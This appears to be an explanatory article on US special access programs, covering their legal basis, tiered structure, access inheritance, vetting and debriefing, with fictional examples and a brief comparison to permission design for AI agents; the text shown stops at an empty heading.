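# Special Access Programs in the US government, and what they offer the design of permissions for AI systems

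## What is a special access program, and how does it differ from ordinary secrecy?

A special access program (SAP) is a set of security rules that the US government applies to certain classified information when it judges the normal rules too weak. The programs protect new weapons, sensitive military operations, intelligence sources and similar secrets. To see the material, a person needs separate approval for that program, a briefing on it and a signed secrecy agreement, as well as an ordinary security clearance. Officials describe someone who has completed these steps as "read in". The Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, has published the largest set of rules on SAPs.

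### Levels, clearances and need to know

SAPs build on the general classification system, whose current rules President Barack Obama set in the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The order defines three levels by the harm officials could reasonably expect from an unauthorized disclosure: damage to national security for Confidential information, serious damage for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. The official who classifies something must be able to identify or describe the damage, and the information must fall into one of eight subject categories, including military plans, intelligence methods and weapons of mass destruction. Officials in serious doubt about whether to classify information should not do so, and those in doubt about the level should choose the lower one. Nobody may classify information to conceal a violation of law or to save an agency from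 embarrassment. These rules also apply to SAPs, because all the information they protect is classified.

Only a limited number of officials may make an original decision to classify information. Anyone else who copies, extracts or summarizes a secret carries its marking over to the new document, a practice called derivative classification. Most classification is derivative. In 2017, the last year with usable figures, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026). Security staff call information with only this ordinary protection "collateral."

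A clearance is an official finding that a person may be trusted with information up to a given level, but it does not by itself grant access. Under section 4.1 of the White House order, a person may have access to classified information only if an agency head or a delegate has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need to know. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) defines need to know as a determination that someone requires specific classified information "to perform or assist in a lawful and authorized governmental function". An analyst with a Top Secret clearance who studies submarines is not entitled to see a file about a radar contract, even if it is classified only Secret. The order allows agencies to waive need to know for historical researchers, former presidents and some former senior appointees, who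 must still meet the other two conditions.

For collateral information, the person who holds the document usually decides whether a colleague needs it. There is often no list of everyone who knows the secret. The order also requires agency heads to make classified information accessible "to the maximum extent possible" to people who meet the three conditions. Sharing by default is probably right for most secrets, but it means that the last barrier is often one employee's judgment.

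Ordinary secrecy and SAPs both require a need to know, but in a SAP the holder of the information does not make that judgment. A designated official approves each named person beforehand, and a central record shows who gave the approval and when. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024), the directive that sets the Pentagon's general rules for SAPs, limits access to the minimum number of people necessary and requires that each of them contribute to carrying out or overseeing the program.

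### The test for creating a program

Section 4.3 of the White House order restricts who may create a SAP. Unless the president authorizes someone else, only the secretaries of State, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the attorney general, the director of national intelligence and their principal deputies have the power. They must keep the number of programs "at an absolute minimum". They may create one in either of two situations:

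- A statute requires the program.
- The official makes a specific finding that the threat to particular information, or its vulnerability, is exceptional, and that the normal criteria for access at the same classification level would not protect it well enough.

The official must make both parts of the finding, so a secret under exceptional threat does not qualify if the ordinary rules for Secret or Top Secret material would protect it. A program must also keep the number of people with regular access "reasonably small", and the agency head or principal deputy must review it every year to see whether it still meets the order's requirements.

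The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024), an instruction that sets out procedures under the directive, requires anyone proposing new protection to submit a plan. The plan must describe the secret in plain language, explain why collateral controls are insufficient, and give criteria for ending the protection. If officials reach no decision within 210 days and nobody grants a waiver, the proposal moves automatically to termination.

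It is harder to judge how much the test restrains officials. The order doesn't define what makes a threat exceptional, and the head of the department that wants the protection makes the finding. Lauren Harper of the Knight First Amendment Institute makes a similar complaint about classification generally, calling "damage to the national security" a vague phrase that Congress should have strictly defined. Section 4.3 at least requires the official to make a case about specific information rather than appeal to sensitivity in general.

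Executive Order 13526, which defines the rules for Confidential, Secret and Top Secret information, remains in force. Michael Thomas, who directs the Information Security Oversight Office, the National Archives office that oversees classification, described the order's role in *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026) in August 2026. He had signed *ISOO Notice 2026-05* (2026), on appeals against classification decisions, under the same order on August 17. A president can rewrite most of the classification system without Congress, because nearly all of it rests on executive orders, with nuclear weapons information as the main exception. The Public Interest Declassification Board (2026), which advises on declassification, told Congress in May that its work over the past year had centered partly on structural reform of how the government manages classified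 information.

### Why "above Top Secret" is wrong

Top Secret is the highest level of classification, although journalists and novelists often describe SAPs as a level above it. Section 1.2 of the order lists the three levels and forbids any other term for identifying classified information, except where a statute provides one. The Pentagon's entry rules require a candidate for a SAP to hold a current Secret or Top Secret clearance, depending on the program. Some SAPs therefore require only a Secret clearance, yet a general with a Top Secret clearance may have no access to them.

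A document's classification level indicates how much damage its release would do, while the program determines which people may read it. Markings show both. According to AcqNotes, a reference site on defense purchasing, a SAP document carries the words "Special Access Required" followed by the program's nickname or code word, in addition to the classification level.

People make the same error about sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which is also a kind of handling. SCI is the intelligence agencies' term for material about intelligence sources, methods and analysis that they handle in formal compartments. The agencies organize it through controlled access programs, under the director of national intelligence, who heads the US intelligence community.

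SCI control systems can be counted as SAPs under the executive order, but in daily administration the two are separate. The order has a single concept of a special access program and assigns those concerning intelligence sources, methods and activities to the director of national intelligence. On that reading, AcqNotes is right to call SCI control systems perhaps the best-known intelligence SAPs. But CDSE's *Information Security*, a training text from the Pentagon's security education center, lists collateral information, SAPs and SCI as distinct parts of the department's information security program. SAPs and SCI have different governing directives and separately accredited rooms, though one room can qualify for both. The Pentagon's intelligence under secretary has to work with the director's staff to make sure that the two systems do not use the same program names. From here on, "SAP" means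 a program in the Pentagon's SAP system, not an SCI control system, unless the context shows otherwise.

### Types and categories

The Pentagon sorts SAPs into two types by whether the government admits they exist. For an acknowledged program, the government confirms that it exists but keeps details such as its technologies, materials or techniques secret. Its funding is generally unclassified, according to the *Glossary Handbook*, a Pentagon training glossary from 2012. For an unacknowledged program, officials may not even confirm to unauthorized people that it exists. Under the Department of Defense instruction, the form that gives a contractor its security requirements normally goes through a standard unclassified system if the program is acknowledged. If the program is unacknowledged, classified forms go to a designated security office.

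A waived program is an unacknowledged program with even tighter limits on reporting and access. The secretary of defense may grant this status after determining that the standard reports to Congress would harm national security. A few congressional leaders then receive the information instead. A program's classification level does not determine its type, so the government can acknowledge a Top Secret program while declining to acknowledge a Secret one.

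Older descriptions also divide SAPs by subject. When the Pentagon reissued its instruction in 2013, the Federation of American Scientists (2013) listed the categories as intelligence, acquisition, and operations and support. Intelligence programs protect the planning and execution of especially sensitive intelligence or counterintelligence work. Acquisition programs protect the research, development, testing and purchase of new systems. Operations and support programs protect the planning and execution of sensitive military activities. A stealth aircraft could start in an acquisition program, which keeps its design from foreign engineers, and later involve operations and support secrets, such as where it flies and what it is for.

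The 2024 rules no longer set out these categories, although the phrase "acquisition SAPs" still appears in the Department of Defense directive's instructions for the department's testing director. The directive now divides SAPs by how widely the department intends to share them, rather than by the kind of secret they hold. *Joint Force Integration* SAPs hold capabilities that the department wants military commands and the wider community of SAP users to combine and use together. *Strategic Enabler* SAPs hold information that supports long-term competition with rival states and warrants narrower sharing.

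### From wartime compartments to the 2024 reforms

The practice predates the term "special access program." During the Second World War, General Leslie Groves divided the work on the atomic bomb into compartments, so that most of the workers did not know what they were building. Allied codebreakers shared decrypted German messages, under the name Ultra, only with a short list of specially briefed readers. The planners of the Normandy landings kept their own list of people allowed to know the place and date.

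President Richard Nixon's Executive Order 11652 formally recognized such programs in 1972 by letting departments impose special requirements on access to classified information, including communications intelligence and cryptography. President Jimmy Carter's 1978 order used the phrase "special access programs" and made most of them expire after five years unless officials renewed them. In April 1982, President Ronald Reagan replaced it with Executive Order 12356, which kept a section on SAPs but dropped the automatic expiry. A military buildup was producing many new secrets at the time. The F-117 stealth aircraft, for example, first flew in 1981, but the Air Force did not acknowledge it until November 1988. Congress was funding a growing set of weapons that few of its members could ask about, and in December 1987 it enacted section 119 of title 10 of the US Code, which requires the Pentagon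 to report on its SAPs.

The rules for starting programs tightened over the next decade. President Bill Clinton's *Executive Order 12958* (1995) allowed only a handful of senior officials to create SAPs and introduced a requirement that they first find an exceptional threat, which Obama's order later kept. The Pentagon meanwhile tried to make security practice more uniform. In January 1998 it sent out a first supplement to the government's security manual for contractors, with guidance specific to SAPs, which it revised in the Department of Defense's *Overprint to the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual Supplement* (2004). In 1997 a bipartisan commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan found a deep "culture of secrecy" in the executive branch and urged Congress to put classification itself into law, but Congress largely ignored the recommendation.

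The most recent reforms respond to a different worry, that the programs hide useful capabilities from the government's own forces. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks issued guidance for an overhaul in July 2023, and a directive and an instruction made it permanent in September 2024. They sort SAPs into a lasting structure of tiers. New secrets should go into existing programs where they fit, and new top-level groupings should be exceptions. Officials must approve a protected capability for disclosure to military planners as soon as they expect it to have a possible operational effect within 36 months. The department should also share SAP information with suitable foreign governments as far as practicable. A revised security manual followed in January 2025. These reforms don't loosen the entry requirements for individuals, but they do require the people guarding a secret to consider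 who will eventually need it.

### The connection with AI permissions

An AI agent uses an AI model to read data and take actions through software tools. Whoever holds a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, can run it. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a presidential memo of June 2026 directed national security agencies to protect advanced models, and the data centers that power them, from foreign adversaries. Someone must also decide what each agent may know and do. A general finding that an agent is trustworthy would not settle this, just as a clearance does not settle it for a person. People who design permissions therefore look at special access programs, which are built around specific, recorded decisions about access.

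## How is a protected secret divided into layers?

The Pentagon arranges its SAPs as a tree. Broad programs at the top contain narrower ones, and the secrets are at the ends of the branches. A person admitted to a broad program can usually see everything under it. The Department of Defense instruction of September 2024 sets out the current design. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, an index of current rules with entries dated as late as August 28, 2026, lists no amendment to it.

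The redesign followed worries that officials were using SAPs too freely. Edwards (2023), in *John Plumb*, reported that Deputy Secretary Hicks was overseeing a review of the department's use of SAPs, both for space programs and more widely. Hicks also signed a new classification policy for space. According to Breaking Defense's *DoD completely rewrites classification policy for secret space programs* (2024), John Plumb, then the Pentagon's senior official for space policy, said that a space program would now need a technical rationale for SAP status and that a military service's policy decision would not be enough.

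### Three tiers and two kinds of program

Tier 1 consists of *umbrellas*, each covering a family of related secrets. Umbrellas are divided into *compartments* at tier 2 and *sub-compartments* at tier 3 and below. Under the instruction, each umbrella, compartment and sub-compartment counts as a SAP in its own right, so an umbrella with two compartments and five sub-compartments makes eight SAPs, even if all eight concern one kind of submarine. Under the Department of Defense security manual, a department-wide classification guide protects facts about the number of SAPs and of people in them, so outsiders can't count the SAPs or tell from public figures whether the reform has made the structure more compact.

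A *structural* SAP holds no secrets and only organizes the tree, while a *content* SAP protects particular secrets. Only a structural SAP may have other SAPs beneath it. Umbrellas are structural. A compartment can be either kind, but it must be structural if it has sub-compartments.

Officials must also protect each secret at the lowest possible tier, because access to a tier includes access to everything beneath it. Suppose a compartment held an engine secret and also had four sub-compartments. A mechanic who needed the engine secret would have to enter the compartment, and would gain access to all four sub-compartments too. If the engine secret had its own sub-compartment, officials could admit the mechanic to that alone. The ban on placing anything beneath a content SAP has the same effect, since access to one never includes access to another program.

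However, officials must also group similar secrets into a single SAP, which several parts of the department may share. If the Navy and the Air Force develop similar coatings, one content SAP may protect both, with each service as a "stakeholder" and one of them leading the work on the SAP's rules. Sharing makes the two services less likely to guard the same technology to different standards. But a single content SAP can then hold several capabilities, and someone admitted for the Navy's coating may be able to see the Air Force's.

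Staff learn from classification guides which facts belong in which layer. The SAP Central Office, which runs the system day to day under the deputy secretary, publishes one guide for the whole department and one for each umbrella. Each content SAP has an annex that identifies its own secrets. The annex may not exceed the scope of the umbrella's guide, so a program manager cannot quietly widen a program by rewriting its annex.

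### Inheritance

Anyone with access to a SAP also has access to the SAPs beneath it, unless the director of the SAP Central Office explicitly makes an exception. Access does not extend upward or sideways, so being admitted to one sub-compartment does not give someone access to the compartment above it or the sub-compartment next to it.

The rule saves paperwork because an official who oversees an umbrella with thirty sub-compartments needs one approval instead of thirty. The manual also lets security staff show people who enter at umbrella level where they can review the secrets, instead of taking them through each one.

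Inheritance is also the loosest part of the design. The department's policy limits each SAP to the minimum number of people necessary, but an approver who admits someone to an umbrella doesn't have to ask whether that person needs each program below it. Inherited access apparently extends even to sub-compartments that officials add years later, because the rule isn't limited to programs that exist on the day of the approval. And because access is the default, if officials forget to make an exception for a very sensitive sub-compartment, it is open to everyone with access to the level above.

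The scope of an exception is less clear. The wording seems to let the director except either a sub-compartment, shutting out everyone who would have inherited access to it, or one person, without affecting anyone else's access.

Some access does not follow the hierarchy of umbrellas and compartments. A *portfolio* gives access to a group of SAPs that usually share a topic or mission, wherever they sit in the hierarchy. Each year the deputy secretary also approves a structure that gives the holders of certain posts access to all Pentagon SAPs. A chart of the hierarchy therefore cannot show who has access to what, so the department relies on a central database of people and their approvals.

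The divisions also apply inside buildings. Several programs can share one secure facility, but if some staff there have not been briefed on all of them, the manual requires a separate room or set of rooms within the facility.

### Two classes of sharing

Each umbrella's contents belong to either the Joint Force Integration class or the more tightly held Strategic Enabler class. In practice, the classes differ mostly in how easily a new person can get access.

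For a Joint Force Integration SAP, each military service or agency may delegate approval of candidates to its lowest practical level. The approver considers whether a candidate could help separate but related programs work together, and may give credit for an approval the candidate already holds in a comparable SAP. For a Strategic Enabler SAP, the organization's central SAP staff or the program's manager decides. They may not consider a candidate's potential for collaboration or give credit for an existing approval elsewhere.

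The Department of Defense directive took effect on the same day as the instruction, but the two are not fully consistent. The directive tells approvers to consider a person's possible involvement in related SAPs, without distinguishing between the classes. Approvers for Strategic Enabler SAPs presumably follow the stricter text.

Inheritance works the same way in both classes, so the extra protection for a Strategic Enabler umbrella applies mainly to entry. Once somebody has entered, everything beneath the umbrella is as open to them as it would be in the other class, unless the director has made exceptions or the instruction's special limits on waived programs apply.

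### Who may change the tree

Changes near the top need more senior approval. For most changes lower down, the director of the SAP Central Office needs the agreement of the SAP Senior Working Group, a committee of SAP directors from across the department.

| Change | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Create or remove an umbrella | Secretary or deputy secretary of defense |
| Change an umbrella's classification, or whether the government acknowledges it | Deputy secretary |
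| Create any program, at any tier, for a "new and novel" secret | Deputy secretary (the directive also names the secretary) |
| Create or remove other compartments and sub-compartments, or change their scope, classification or acknowledgment | Director, with the working group's agreement |
| Add a secret to an existing program | Director, with the working group's agreement |
| Remove a secret from a program that will continue | The organization responsible for the secret, with the working group's agreement |

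If members disagree, the question goes to a more senior committee. A new umbrella also cannot start until 30 days after the director notifies the congressional defense committees in writing.

The decision on even a small sub-compartment goes to the deputy secretary if the secret is "new and novel", but the instruction doesn't define that phrase. The working group, which the director chairs, judges whether a secret is novel. If it finds that the secret resembles existing ones, the decision stays with the director. That may be sensible for routine additions, but it also gives the Central Office considerable influence over which cases its superiors see.

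### The life of a secret

To protect a new secret, the cognizant authority (the head of the service, agency or senior office that wants the protection) asks the SAP Central Office to open a project. The office normally opens it inside the *Transitional Repository*, a permanent umbrella for SAPs that officials are setting up or closing down, and assigns it a unique number. The secret therefore apparently receives special protection before anyone has approved a lasting place for it.

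The cognizant authority then has 45 calendar days to submit a plan for placing the secret in the tree. The plan makes the case for special protection, proposes a location and a classification level, and sets conditions for sharing the capability with military commands. It also recommends whether the government should acknowledge the program and whether to share the capability with foreign governments.

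The plan comes with a draft annex to the classification guide. The annex describes the capability's intended effect in the field in two versions, one for people inside the program and one for people with only an ordinary clearance. If officials cannot write anything safe for the second group, they may mark that version as not releasable. The cognizant authority's principal must endorse in writing any plan that asks for a new umbrella or compartment, or for extra time. The department's lawyers review any plan that results in a new program.

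The working group assesses the plan, and the project should usually join an existing SAP. Officials may instead create a new program, or terminate the project if the secret fails the executive order's test. A project that is still undecided at 210 days ends automatically unless it has a waiver. Only the secretary or deputy secretary may grant a waiver to a project that would create an umbrella.

Under the 210-day limit, officials can lose the extra protection by delaying. Without the limit, they could leave a secret awaiting approval indefinitely and never have to defend that protection. The waiver weakens the limit because the instruction sets no maximum length for one. Termination doesn't make the information public, since it can remain classified under ordinary controls or move to another SAP.

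As a weapon moves from research to production and then into service, officials open new numbered projects for the new facts that need protection. They can also propose moving a secret to a SAP where it fits better, but they must explain how the move would affect cooperation with other agencies and foreign governments.

At the annual review, organizations that share a program must jointly confirm that its secrets still need the program's protection. The review also covers whether commands are ready to receive a capability and whether the department should share it with other agencies or foreign governments.

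Closing an umbrella or compartment should be rare. More often, officials remove one secret and leave the program standing for the others. When they do close a program, it enters "closeout", during which staff remove people's access, end the inheritances and deal with contracts, documents and computers. Special protection continues until they finish. The program then has one of two endings:

- **Archive.** The secret is no longer in active use but remains too sensitive for ordinary controls. It keeps its former protection, and inheritance ends. Only the SAP offices directly concerned retain access, though they may admit others whose current work requires it.
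- **Termination.** The secret has moved to ordinary controls or to another SAP, or there is nothing left to protect.

Archiving is reasonable for, say, a retired sensor whose weaknesses would reveal those of its successor. But the instruction sets no time limit on archiving, so secrets could also stay archived because nobody wants to reconsider them.

### Knowing, planning and using

The tree governs who may know a secret, while a separate process governs what commanders may do with the capability behind it. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officer, runs this process for the *combatant commands*, which conduct operations in a region or a field such as space. The process separates three permissions that people might expect to come together.

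*Inclusion*, the step with the 36-month trigger, lets a command know about a capability. The director of the SAP Central Office approves inclusion after consulting the department's policy staff, the chairman's staff, and the official who oversees the program. Under the directive, inclusion gives no authority "to plan, deploy, or employ the capability."

Even so, after inclusion the organization that developed the capability no longer has sole control over access to the secret. The chairman gains the power to admit people to it, accredit rooms for it and authorize the computers that hold it, and may delegate all three powers. Officials can avoid this by waiving the requirement to move to the next stage, but two paragraphs of the instruction differ on who grants the waiver. One gives the decision to the director, and the other to the program's overseer and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

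*Apportionment* lets combatant commanders plan with the capability. The responsible SAP office must nominate it at least 18 months before its planned initial operational capability, the date when forces should first be able to use it. If testers find it effective earlier than that, the nomination is due at that point. The request must include a written legal review, including a weapons review, and a recommendation on who should approve deployment and use. The deputy secretary makes the decision, but officials must first consider whether the capability still needs a SAP. This is a good time to consider it because many more people are about to learn of the capability.

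The chairman apportions capabilities and information, not the SAPs that protect them. Permission to include a decoy in plans does not give a commander access to everything else in the decoy's program.

*Deployment and employment*, meaning sending the capability out and using it, require a further approval. The apportionment decision sets how senior the approver must be, and only the president or the secretary of defense can approve some capabilities. The under secretary for policy writes guidance on these approval levels, which is meant to give priority to capabilities that are scarce, highly sensitive or reserved for a particular contingency.

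It makes sense to separate permission to plan with a secret capability from permission to use it, because the two carry different risks. Telling a planner about a jammer adds another person who could leak it. Using the jammer may reveal it to an enemy even if no planner has leaked it. The department can also withdraw permission to plan (deapportionment), and must do so before it starts removing the secret's protection.

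### A fictional example

The following program, people and dates are invented. An umbrella called QUIET HARBOR covers uncrewed submarines and belongs to the Joint Force Integration class. It has two structural compartments and five content sub-compartments:

- VESSEL
  - hull coating
  - engine
  - navigation
- PAYLOAD
  - a decoy that imitates the sound of a larger submarine
  - a jammer that blinds sensors on the seabed

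It is January 2028. The decoy is ready, and the deputy secretary has apportioned it on the condition that the secretary of defense approves each use. The jammer should reach initial operational capability in January 2030, 24 months away, so officials have already told the commands about it under the 36-month rule. They have until July 2028 to nominate it for apportionment, unless testers find it effective sooner.

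Abara oversees the whole umbrella. Brandt manages the PAYLOAD compartment, and Costa is a chemist who works on the hull coating. Dunn plans operations at a combatant command and has separate approvals for the decoy and the jammer. The last column of the table shows what happens if the director exempts the jammer from inheritance, assuming the exemption also applies to people who already have access.

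| Person | Admitted to | May see | May plan with | May see after the exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abara | QUIET HARBOR umbrella | All five sub-compartments | Nothing | All except the jammer |
| Brandt | PAYLOAD compartment | Decoy and jammer | Nothing | Decoy |
| Costa | Hull coating sub-compartment | Hull coating | Nothing | Hull coating |
| Dunn | Decoy and jammer sub-compartments | Decoy and jammer | Decoy | Decoy and jammer |

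Abara can see the most but has no authority to use any of it in planning. Dunn may include the decoy in the command's plans, but not yet the jammer. None of the four may order the decoy's use.

Under the exception, Abara and Brandt lose access to the jammer because they had it only through the layers above it. Dunn keeps access because Dunn was approved for that sub-compartment by name. Until someone nominates Abara for it separately, Dunn, a planner at a distant command, can see something that Abara, the umbrella's overseer, cannot.

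Before the exception, Brandt and Dunn could see the same secrets, but under different kinds of approval. If officials add a sixth sub-compartment to PAYLOAD in 2029, Brandt will get access to it immediately, while Dunn will need another approval.

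## How does a person get into a program, stay in it and leave it?

Someone already in a SAP has to nominate each newcomer, who cannot apply directly. Several officials then review the request. The Department of Defense security manual of January 2025 governs most of the steps, and the instruction of September 2024 sets out who makes the final decision. This section illustrates the steps with Eze, an invented candidate for the fictional QUIET HARBOR umbrella. Eze is an acoustics engineer at a defense contractor and has skills that would help the team building the submarine decoy.

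### The nomination

A nominator must already have access to the program, and the manual forbids people to nominate themselves. Brandt, who manages the PAYLOAD compartment, can nominate Eze for the decoy sub-compartment. Dunn, the military planner, can too, but can't nominate Eze for the whole compartment because Dunn isn't read into it. Costa, the hull chemist, can't nominate Eze for either.

This rule ensures that every request comes from someone who knows what the work involves. But an outsider with the right skills may never get in, because they can't ask to join a program they have never heard of.

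Brandt fills in a program access request with Eze's details, qualifications and reason for needing the information. One request may cover several programs if the same official approves access to all of them. A complete file also includes a screening questionnaire less than a year old, with an explanation of every "yes" answer. The services and agencies may not add requirements unless the under secretary for intelligence and security grants an exception.

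The candidate must meet four conditions:

- US citizenship, which may be one of several citizenships.
- A final Secret or Top Secret clearance, depending on the program.
- Enrollment in continuous vetting, a system of checks on clearance holders that runs between formal investigations.
- For a contractor's nominee, a current contract security form or consultant agreement that authorizes SAP access.

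If a candidate fails any condition except citizenship, the nominator can submit a letter arguing that access would be in the department's interest. The SAP office of the service or agency decides, and nobody can ask it to reconsider a refusal. The Department of Defense instruction also lets senior SAP officials admit people with interim clearances case by case.

### The questionnaire

The questionnaire is short. ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for people with clearances, published the five topics from the October 2020 version of the manual:

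- Immediate relatives with foreign citizenship, and dual citizenship in the family.
- Continuing contact with foreigners outside official business, and foreign financial interests.
- Private foreign travel since the last investigation.
- An arrest since the last investigation, or the suspension, denial or revocation of a clearance or access.
- Debts in collection, garnished wages, tax liens or bankruptcy.

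A "yes" answer leads to further review but does not disqualify anyone. Under the 2025 manual, officials treat a candidate or relative who is a citizen of both the US and another country as a US citizen. Officials may not base a risk assessment solely on someone's nationality or country of origin.

A September 2021 memo from Deputy Secretary Hicks exempted Senate-confirmed appointees, senior White House officials, members of Congress and certain committee staff from filling in the form, and the 2025 manual still refers to that memo for its exceptions. A Pentagon spokesman said the memo put a long-standing practice in writing. But ClearanceJobs pointed out that officials who never go through a clearance investigation would not be in continuous vetting either, and are unlikely to start reporting their foreign contacts.

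### Review and decision

A security reviewer first checks that the file is complete and compares it with the clearance database. The reviewer may recommend a closer look but is not allowed to disqualify the candidate.

Suppose Eze has answered "yes" because a brother is a Canadian citizen. The government manager responsible for the work decides whether Eze has a need to know. The program security officer gets current threat information from intelligence and counterintelligence staff, then recommends approval or refusal. An officer who objects must record a risk assessment and the reasons for objecting.

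If Eze had answered "no" to every question, the review would be lighter, but the Department of Defense manual is unclear about how much. It exempts the program security officer from signing the request, then requires the same officer to validate the need to know and to agree or object. This may be a drafting error, because the parallel passage for "yes" answers assigns the need-to-know decision to the government manager.

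The manual also has two conflicting rules for damaging information, such as an old arrest, that a candidate first reveals on the questionnaire. One lets the nomination proceed while the security officer weighs the risk. The other requires staff to stop processing the nomination until they confirm that the candidate's organization reported the information and that the department's clearance agency has ruled on it. The second rule is safer for the program but could delay an honest candidate for some time.

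The access approval authority decides. This official may refuse because the candidate isn't eligible, lacks a need to know, or poses a particular risk to the program. The official must keep a summary of the reasons for a refusal and send it to the nominator with the security officer's risk assessment, but has no duty to send it to the candidate. Brandt could then drop the nomination or, where national security permits, ask Eze for more facts and start again. A refusal for lack of need to know is final, although Brandt may return to the same authority with a better justification.

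A candidate who is already in another SAP may get in more easily. In the Joint Force Integration class, officials may not deny eligibility to someone with access to a SAP of the same sensitivity, category and type. This rule applies only if the person has a valid need to know, no new disqualifying information and a recent questionnaire with no "yes" answers. Eze has a Canadian brother, so the guarantee would not apply. A service's SAP office may still accept Eze's earlier approval, but it must record that it did so.

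### Who may approve whom

The instruction assigns the decision according to the candidate's employer and the class of program.

| Person to be read in | Program | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon staff, contractors and consultants | Joint Force Integration | An official at the lowest practical level of the service or agency, if it delegates that far |
| Pentagon staff, contractors and consultants | Strategic Enabler | The director of the SAP office concerned, or the program manager |
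| Officials elsewhere in the executive branch, in Congress or in the courts | Any Pentagon SAP | The deputy secretary of defense or the director of the SAP Central Office |
| Foreign nationals | Any Pentagon SAP | The same two officials, who may delegate by exception |
| US personnel | A foreign government's program | That government, or the director if it has delegated the decision |

QUIET HARBOR is in the Joint Force Integration class, so a fairly junior official could approve Eze's access. For most Strategic Enabler SAPs, the director of a SAP office may delegate approvals to the office's staff. For waived programs, only the deputy director or a named alternate may stand in for the director. The director of the SAP Central Office may approve access to any Pentagon SAP unless the secretary or deputy secretary has withheld that power.

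Approval may also require consultation. An organization that wants to read in someone at a combatant command must first contact the Joint Staff's SAP office and the command's own SAP control officer. This prevents a program from reading in a commander's staff without the command's knowledge. For White House staff and political appointees, the director coordinates with the SAP office of the under secretary for policy.

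The Department of Defense directive includes an exception that is not in the instruction's table. When other departments help develop or approve plans that use protected capabilities, the under secretary for policy's Special Technical Operations cell approves their access, unless the deputy secretary assigns that decision elsewhere.

Before a foreigner can be considered individually, their government must have one agreement with the United States on protecting classified information in general and another committing it to SAP standards equivalent to the Pentagon's. The person also needs an equivalent clearance. If a foreign government nominates somebody who also holds another country's citizenship, the secretary or deputy secretary must normally approve, even if the program is already open to the nominating government.

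### The agreement, the briefing and the polygraph

After approval, Eze must sign the program's indoctrination agreement before hearing any secrets. Anyone who refuses to sign is denied access. After signing, Eze gets a briefing on what the program protects and how to protect it. Only the secretary, the deputy secretary or a designee can waive the access request or the agreement. Foreigners generally sign a different document, because the standard form is written for people who are subject to US law.

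Everyone in a SAP can also be given random counterintelligence polygraphs if the authorities responsible for the program decide to use them. According to Tully Rinckey's *Air Force Special Access Program (AF SAP) Appeals Process*, a guide from a law firm that represents people who have lost access, the questions cover espionage, sabotage, terrorism, undisclosed foreign contacts and improper disclosure of classified material. Officials may also order a polygraph to resolve a specific concern.

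Only the department's secretary or deputy secretary can make a polygraph a condition of entry, and the requirement must then apply to every candidate. A counterintelligence polygraph may not be the only basis for granting or denying access, unless one of those officials allows an exception. The rules treat a refusal more severely than a bad result, since a person with SAP access who refuses the test loses that access immediately, pending further action.

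### Access to many programs at once

So far each approval has been for a named program. The instruction also provides two much broader kinds of access.

Each year the deputy secretary approves a list of posts with access to every Pentagon SAP, the closest thing in the system to a master key. The director of the SAP Central Office approves the individuals who receive this access. The yearly approval means a senior official must review the list again, but it does not require a separate justification for each program, and the instruction does not limit the number of posts.

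Portfolios are narrower, although the instruction describes them as giving access to "a significant number of programs". The director, together with the SAP offices of the oversight authorities, designates portfolios. The SAP Senior Working Group approves which programs and secrets go into a portfolio and how access to it will work.

The Department of Defense directive also puts the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in charge of a SAP Corporate Portfolio Program. The name suggests portfolio access for companies, but the one sentence assigning this role does not specify which companies qualify or what their staff may see.

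Auditors, polygraph examiners and specialists who search for listening devices also work across many programs, but they rarely need to understand the secrets. The directive orders a separate process that gives them the information their jobs require and limits the need for detailed briefings. An auditor can check an invoice for the decoy without learning how it imitates a larger submarine. This process seems better designed than the master list because it adjusts what people learn as well as which programs they can enter.

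### The limits on contractors

A contractor's employee needs both a personal approval and a contract that covers the program. The contract security form has an addendum, often classified, that lists the programs or portfolios the company may enter. If the addendum lists the decoy but not the jammer, Eze can't see the jammer, even if Brandt thinks Eze would be useful there.

The contract also limits Eze's access over time. Someone who changes jobs can ask to carry SAP access to the new organization, but a contractor can do so only while supporting the same contract. When the contract ends, the company may not keep SAP information unless the government contracting office authorizes it in writing. The company also needs written permission to use SAP information in its own research.

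Until the government approves more, a lead contractor and a potential subcontractor may discuss only general topics that do not reveal the agency or the scope of the work. The lead contractor must explain why it wants that company and submit a draft security form before it can release any secrets.

### Staying in

Once in the program, Eze must confirm the questionnaire answers or complete a new questionnaire every year. Eze must also take annual training, preferably face to face. Failure to update the questionnaire can lead to suspension or revocation of access.

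Eze must report private foreign travel at least 30 days ahead and official foreign travel at least 14 business days ahead, unless there is a good reason for shorter notice. Under the manual, a visit to a foreign embassy in Washington counts as foreign travel. A security officer interviews Eze within five business days of Eze's return. Eze must report suspicious foreign contacts immediately.

Some programs also limit the number of places. A service or agency can set a quota or create "billets", which tie access to particular jobs. Security officers and computer administrators count toward the limit, which makes it harder to overlook the access that support staff need. Someone who is both a reserve officer and a contractor takes two places, so that officials can end one kind of access without ending the other.

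A person who is away from their home location for more than 180 days is normally debriefed and loses access, unless they still need the information where they are going or the SAP office grants a written exception. The rule also covers medical leave, parental leave and activation with the National Guard. It is a useful safeguard because a person's need to know can lapse without misconduct, and managers have little reason to notice when it does.

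### Leaving

A debriefing is a formal exit interview. Eze must return all program material and identify every security container Eze could open. The security officer explains what Eze may put on a résumé, how to submit writing for review before publication, and whom to call if a stranger asks about the program. The officer then records the end of Eze's access in the central database.

A person's access ends the day they leave the program, but their duty of secrecy continues. The secrecy agreement they signed is an enforceable contract with the government, and only a specific written notice can release them from it, even after they sign the exit form.

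People can't keep their access by refusing to cooperate. If Eze refuses to sign, the officer gives the debriefing aloud before a witness, and the officer and witness sign a note of the refusal. If staff have tried to reach someone by phone or mail and can't find them within 30 days, they complete the debriefing on paper. They must also check whether the person still has any SAP material.

### Suspension and revocation

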